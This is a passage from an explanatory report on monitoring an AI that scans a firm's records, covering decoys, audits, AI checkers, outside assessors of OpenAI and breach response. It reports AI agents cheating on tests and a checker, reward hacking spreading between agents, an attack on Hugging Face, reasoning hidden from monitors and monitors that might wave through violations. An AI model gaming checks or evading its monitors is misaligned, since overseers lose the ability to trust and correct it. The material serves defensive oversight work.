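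### Decoys catch thieves better than snoops

Planted violations test whether the monitor notices wrongdoing. Decoy records, the false entries planted in the store, test whether someone is reading what they shouldn't. If one record in 1,000 is a decoy, a person who opens n records at random hits at least one with probability

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is 63% for 1,000 records and 99.3% for 5,000. A thief who copies all 15 million will take about 15,000 decoys.

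But somebody who opens 20 records about an ex-partner has only a 2% chance of opening a decoy. One decoy in every 50 records would raise this to 33%, but it would mean keeping 300,000 false records in the store, many of them apparently written by real employees. A curious administrator also knows whom they want to read about, and can ignore any record that looks out of place.

Decoys are also harder to use in a monitored store, because the monitor opens every one during its daily scan. To avoid constant false alarms, the firm has to exempt the monitor's account, which is the one a thief would most like to steal. The firm can still catch a thief who uses that account by filling the decoys with things a thief will try to use, such as a fake password that sets off an alarm when anyone enters it. The thieves who used Drift's tokens were searching for passwords, so they might well have tried one.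 The alarm would come after the theft, but perhaps months before the firm would otherwise have learned of it.

To catch targeted snooping, an auditor has to examine individual cases, as the NSA's did. Reviewers at the firm request full records about 25 times a day. If the auditor picks five of each day's requests at random and asks what each was for, an employee who makes one improper request a month has a 93% chance of having at least one of them checked within a year (1 − 0.8¹²). If the auditor recognises only half of the improper requests, the chance of catching the employee falls to 72%.

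The employee whose records were opened may be better able than the auditor to judge whether the reviewer had a good reason. An auditor might accept "possible conflict of interest" as a reason, but the employee would know if the reviewer was her ex-husband.

### Using AI to check AI

No auditor can read 500,000 records a day to find what the monitor missed, so an operator will want to use a second model. Outside investigators already had to use a model to read records after about 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated to cheat on cybersecurity tests and, in the process, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, although that model had taken part in the attack.

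The team found the model unreliable at this work but said reading everything by hand was "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They saw no cases of the model lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed any. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, saw no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thought later models might be different.

Models that work together can also pick up bad behavior from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which about 20,000 agents built on six leading models could cheat on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

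Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new task with no shared history, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These agents were solving problems and competing to pass tests, which isn't a monitor's job. A monitor could cheat by calling everything harmless without reading it. Vaid's experiments don't measure how often that would spread, but they show that catching a cheat doesn't undo its effect on agents that have already seen it. The operator can avoid much of this danger with little effort by starting each checker fresh for every case, with no access to other checkers' verdicts or working notes.

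Some evidence, however, suggests that AI agents can police each other. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems. One agent found a way to fool the proof checker, and the trick spread through a shared library and private messages. Without human intervention, other agents examined the suspicious proofs, warned their peers, filed complaints and suggested repairs. *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* (The Indian Express) reports that some also organised boycotts, and that the researchers recommend giving agents open channels that people can audit.

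That was a case study of a single group, so it shows that agents can report each other but gives little idea of how reliably they do. An operator shouldn't count on them to do it unprompted. The choice of checking model also matters. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes tests in which one model looked for signs that another was secretly pursuing a second task, and its accuracy depended on the two models' relative strength. A weak checker may therefore do badly against a strong monitor, while a second copy of the monitor would share its blind spots, as two similar approvers do.

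A checker that reads only the monitor's output may also catch less over time. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's.

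One response is to inspect a model's internal activity, the numbers it calculates as it works. If the invented firm could do this, it might discover that its monitor had detected a leak and still marked the email as harmless. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough as a primary line of defence. An operator that rents its monitor through an ordinary online service usually can't see the model's internal activity, so it would depend on the vendor to check it.

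A second model is still useful for finding cases that people should look at, but the firm also needs some evidence that doesn't depend on any model's judgement. Planted violations and hash comparisons both provide this, because the firm knows which violations it planted and a simple program can compare two hashes.

### What outside assessors can see and publish

Outsiders can look for problems that the firm's own auditor might prefer not to find. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations, which it calls embedded assessors, to assess its models and safeguards. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company says that, depending on what each assessment needs, they will get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

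The terms differ a good deal. This table draws on ITPro, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and the documents quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on access or publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview and can redact confidential evidence |
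| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing monitors missed | One training run at first; a broader assessment of the monitors awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

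In September, Sam Altman promised outside assessors "employee-like access", but critics say they have far less. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate.

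OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The critics are right about the promise, but even the limited access should let outsiders learn things they otherwise couldn't.

Apollo's publication terms limit what it can report, but readers will at least know where the gaps are. OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI redacts evidence, Apollo can explain how the redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say only if it confirms the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it, but it can report that OpenAI declined to attest.

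Earlier outside reviews varied in how much they disclosed. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside reviewers found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring this summer, but published only a broad summary and hadn't verified the fixes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four AI companies, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although the companies provide access and free use of their models.

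These assessments offer limited reassurance to a business customer worried about privacy. They test whether OpenAI's models misbehave and whether its safeguards would detect it. None of the four November agreements, as described, is meant to check what OpenAI's staff search for in customers' conversations. The privacy audit of Clio came closer to checking this, but it covered published summaries.

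The invented firm would need an assessor with a different brief, who could compare the approved searches with the ones the monitor ran. The works council should help choose the assessor, and the contract should let the assessor tell staff when management withholds something. An internal audit team would usually have wider access and, as Gomez and colleagues describe it, would report directly to the board. Such a team would help if a single administrator were misbehaving, but much less if the board approved of the search for union organisers.

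Gomez and colleagues also point out that audit findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because models and attacks change quickly. Findings about access controls last longer, and findings about decision-making last longest. The firm should therefore repeat its tests with planted violations whenever it updates the monitor, even if it reviews its approval rules only once a year.

### What an operator should report

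AI companies publish few figures that would let outsiders judge their monitors. Anthropic has reported how often its monitors flag artificial attacks, but not how many of those flags reach a human reviewer. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every case that employees had independently flagged. This is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

A more useful report would include:

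- the share of activity that the monitor covers;
- the share of planted violations that reach a reviewer, and the share that reviewers then act on;
- the typical delay between a violation and its detection;
- the number of innocent people flagged, with the number of people monitored.

To get the last figure, the firm needs someone independent to examine a random sample of flags, because planted violations can't provide it. The firm should publish counts as well as percentages, since a false-alarm rate of 1% sounds small but means about 100 people a month.

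Delaney and colleagues recommend that AI companies' risk reports also give the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain the omission of any evidence a reader would expect. They would put details of defences against insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, because a malicious employee could use them to get around those defences. The invented firm could likewise publish its miss rate but keep the planted cases and the location of its decoys secret.

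### Responding to a breach

Suppose somebody enters one of the decoy passwords at the invented firm. The firm should already have decided who can stop the monitor. That person should be reachable at night and shouldn't need permission from the administrators, since one of them may be the culprit.

The first step is to withdraw the encryption keys and cancel the monitor's credentials. Investigators sometimes want to wait before doing this so they can find out who the intruder is. A short wait may be worth it if the intruder already has 15 million records and one more day adds 500,000, or about 3%, but it almost certainly isn't if the theft has only just begun.

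The firm should then disconnect the monitor's machine without wiping or restarting it, because a restart could destroy an intruder's program that exists only in memory. It should suspend automatic log deletion and send a copy of the logs to the outside holder. It should keep any old emails that investigators need but can continue deleting the rest, since keeping them all would only make the store larger.

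The key service's log will help the firm work out which batches of records the thief could have read. The firm should compare the other logs with the hashes its lawyer holds before relying on them. If they don't match, it should treat every record in the store as exposed.

Under the GDPR, an organisation must normally report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay. It may not have to tell them if the stolen data was encrypted and the keys are safe, which is a strong practical reason to store the keys separately from the data. A vendor that runs the monitor must tell the organisation about a breach without undue delay, and the contract should set a limit in hours.

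AI companies have a separate duty to report serious safety incidents. According to Delaney and colleagues, California's SB 53 gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the EU's code of practice gives them two to 15 days, depending on severity. These rules mainly concern dangerous models, so they may not cover a theft of stored conversations.

The firm should contact the people on the list of flags before a blackmailer does, and tell them what was on the list and that a flag isn't a finding of guilt. It should call them or meet in person if the intruder might still be reading email. This will also alert any real wrongdoers, but the thief may already have alerted them. Customers and others who wrote to the staff may need a warning too, since the store holds their messages.

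Meanwhile, the firm has to decide what can continue without a monitor. Email probably can, since the firm can encrypt new messages with a fresh key and scan them once the monitor is back. After three days, 1.5 million records would be waiting. With 500,000 new records arriving each day and the store's limit of 600,000 a day, catching up would take 15 days unless the firm temporarily raised the limit.

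AI agents that can change software or move money are riskier to leave unwatched, because a scan three days later can't undo what they did. While the monitor is off, the firm should pause these agents or require a person to approve each risky action. Otherwise, an attacker could deliberately enter a decoy password, wait for the firm to switch off its monitor, and then use the agents freely.

Any exception should have an end date and a named person responsible for it, so that a short pause in monitoring doesn't continue unnoticed. Before restarting the monitor, the firm should reinstall it from an approved version, issue new keys and credentials, and test it with a new set of planted violations. Someone outside the team that runs the monitor should confirm the results and approve the restart.
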